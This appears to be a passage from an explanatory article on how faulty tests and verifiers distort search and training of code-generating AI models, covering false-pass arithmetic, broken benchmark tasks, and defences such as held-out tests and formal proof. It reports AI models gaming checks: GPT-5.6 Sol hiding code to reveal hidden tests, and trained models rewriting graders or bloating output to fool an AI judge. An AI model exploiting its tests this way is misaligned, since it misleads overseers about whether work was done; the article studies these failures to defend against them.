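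The best numbers of attempts that Stroebl and colleagues found may not apply to current models or longer tasks, and they did not test deliberately varied candidates. Much of the effect came from tasks with especially poor tests. The general pattern has since appeared in robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models*, choosing from 75 candidate robot actions instead of one raised the overall rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with an imperfect checker, and to 49.8% with a perfect one. The imperfect checker's errors removed almost half of the possible gain, and on some tasks safe completion fell as the number of candidates grew.

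### Benchmarks with faulty tests

Developers compare programming models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. Engineers examined 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of these faults make the tests reject correct programs. For example, one task's tests require a function name that the task description never mentions.

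Rejecting correct programs also makes passes less reliable. If only a share s of correct candidates passes, the formula becomes

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

At p = 0.01 and f = 0.02, tests that reject half the correct programs lower the probability that a passing program is correct from a third to a fifth. Stroebl and colleagues regard wrong rejections as a smaller problem because one can generate more candidates. That is true when f is zero, but otherwise generating more candidates also produces more wrong programs that pass.

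Unfair tests can also reward memorization, because a model that has memorized the original repair can supply a detail that the description omits. The repairs are public, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter it had memorized from a later version of the software.

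OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision found that tests that let incomplete work pass were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, while experienced engineers put the share at 9.4%. f can't be calculated from these shares alone, because it also depends on what wrong programs the models write.

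### Candidates aimed at the check

Most of the errors described so far come from programs that attempt the task, get it wrong and happen to pass the tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) distinguishes these programs from ones that exploit the tests, for instance by storing the expected answers or rewriting the grading code. A language model trained to pass tests can learn to write programs that exploit them.

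METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, the model cheated by hiding code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, or by extracting source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

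| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The estimates come from the same runs but differ by a factor of more than 20. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust and relied partly on other benchmarks to judge the model's abilities. It counted only the cheating it detected, so even the lowest figure could be too high. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

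The false-pass formula assumes that f is a fixed property of the tests, which stops being true once a generator has learned how the check works. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates accepted answers into correct and "hacked" ones and defines reward hacking as a rise in acceptance while correctness falls. Suppose that training lowers the share of a model's answers that are correct from 30% to 25% and raises the share that are wrong but pass from 2% to 20%. The pass rate rises from 32% to 45%, which on its own would suggest that the model had improved, but the share of passing answers that are wrong grows from 6% to 44%.

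Searching more widely makes false passes more likely. If one candidate in 1,000 passes by exploiting the tests, and the generator can't produce a correct program, a search over ten candidates yields a false pass about 1% of the time. With 1,000 candidates this rises to 63%, and with 10,000 it happens almost always. In a search that ranks candidates by score, an exploit may also outscore every program that doesn't exploit the tests, and later candidates may then be based on it.

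Variety among the candidates gives little protection, because every candidate faces the same faulty check. Programs built on different principles can contain the same trick for reading the expected answers. In the model of families that fail together, this is a flaw shared across families. It resembles the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, except that the generator needs no purpose of its own, because training on test results is enough to produce the trick.

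Faulty tests don't always make a model worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one in which naturally weak tests added 8.37 to the training reward but changed results on held-out checks by only 0.20. The score became misleading, but the model did not deteriorate. In another experiment, a model learned that an AI judge would accept empty answers, and training collapsed in five of ten runs. The review concludes that a systematic fault is dangerous if the model can find what triggers it. Exploits can also spread through training data. Six models were trained on examples of which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two of them began hacking within 100 steps of further training, and their true performance collapsed.

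### Held-out and independent checks

The simplest defence is to keep some tests out of the search and run them only on the final candidates. If the held-out tests also pass 2% of wrong programs, and their errors are independent of the first set's, a wrong program passes both sets with probability 0.0004. At p = 0.01, a program that passes both is correct with probability 0.96, compared with a third after the first set alone. But if half the wrong programs that pass the first set also pass the second, that probability drops to 0.50. Two sets of tests that miss the same unusual inputs are little better than one, so the checks need to be diverse here.

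Held-out tests remain useful only while their results can't guide the search. Checking more candidates never leads to a worse choice if the checks are exact, but it can if wrong programs sometimes pass. If each wrong program has a 2% chance of passing (f = 0.02), the chance that at least one passes is 18% when ten are checked and 87% when 100 are checked. A small checking budget, like the ten submissions allowed to AlphaCode, therefore also limits false passes.

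The tests also have to be out of the candidates' reach, as METR's experience shows. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes several precautions in a benchmark for programming agents. The grader rebuilds the program from its source code and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or change the score. Some of the original tests are public, so the grader also uses altered versions whose answers the agent has never seen. A faulty interpreter (a program that runs other programs) could pass many tests by ignoring every error, so the tests include programs that should stop with an error. The benchmark's developers also tested their graders with submissions designed to earn credit without doing the work.

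Developers can also test a checker before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes generating many wrong answers and looking for any that the checker accepts but a stricter checker rejects. Finding none is weak reassurance. If 300 wrong programs all fail, f could still be as high as 1%, and at p = 0.01 half the passing programs would then be wrong. The stricter checker is also a stand-in for the target, so the comparison misses faults that both checkers share.

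A different kind of checker is less likely to share the first one's faults. In the training experiments in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code that led an AI judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on output style stopped this. The check required no knowledge of the task, but it could reject only the kind of exploit its designers had already seen. For less obvious faults, human review may be worth its higher cost. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers named weak tests as the main fault more than twice as often as the AI-assisted review did, although nobody knows which figure is more accurate.

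### Formal proof

A proof checker accepts a program or theorem only if every step of its proof follows by fixed rules. Stroebl and colleagues treat such checkers as having no false passes (f = 0). The formula then gives a probability of 1 for any p above zero, so a search can generate any number of candidates and accept the first one that passes. This removes the limit on repeated sampling, at least for statements that are written in the checker's language and that the generator can prove.

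A search can run easier checks first and then use a proof. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve look for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, using a number system with finitely many elements. The score measured how well a program did across a range of sizes, so a program could have passed and still failed at a larger size. A second AI system, Deep Think, then proved that the program's construction always works. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language whose checker verified it.

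A proof shows only that a program meets the written requirement. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list and writes the requirement as "each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker will correctly accept it. The developer also has to require that the output contains the same numbers as the input. The written requirement is a proxy for the intended one, and even a perfect proof checker does not reduce the difference between them. A wide search may make the problem worse, because a program that returns an empty list is easier to find and to prove correct than one that sorts.

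There seems to be little evidence on how often searches prove a statement that nobody intended. The closest is *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which describes experts using AlphaEvolve on their own problems. The experts spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only when they saw the first results.

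Varied candidates can help with this last difficulty. If two programs both satisfy the written statement but give different outputs for the same input, the developer can decide which output was intended. In the sorting example, comparing an empty list with a sorted one would expose the missing requirement. Ten programs that all return an empty list would not expose it, because their outputs don't differ.
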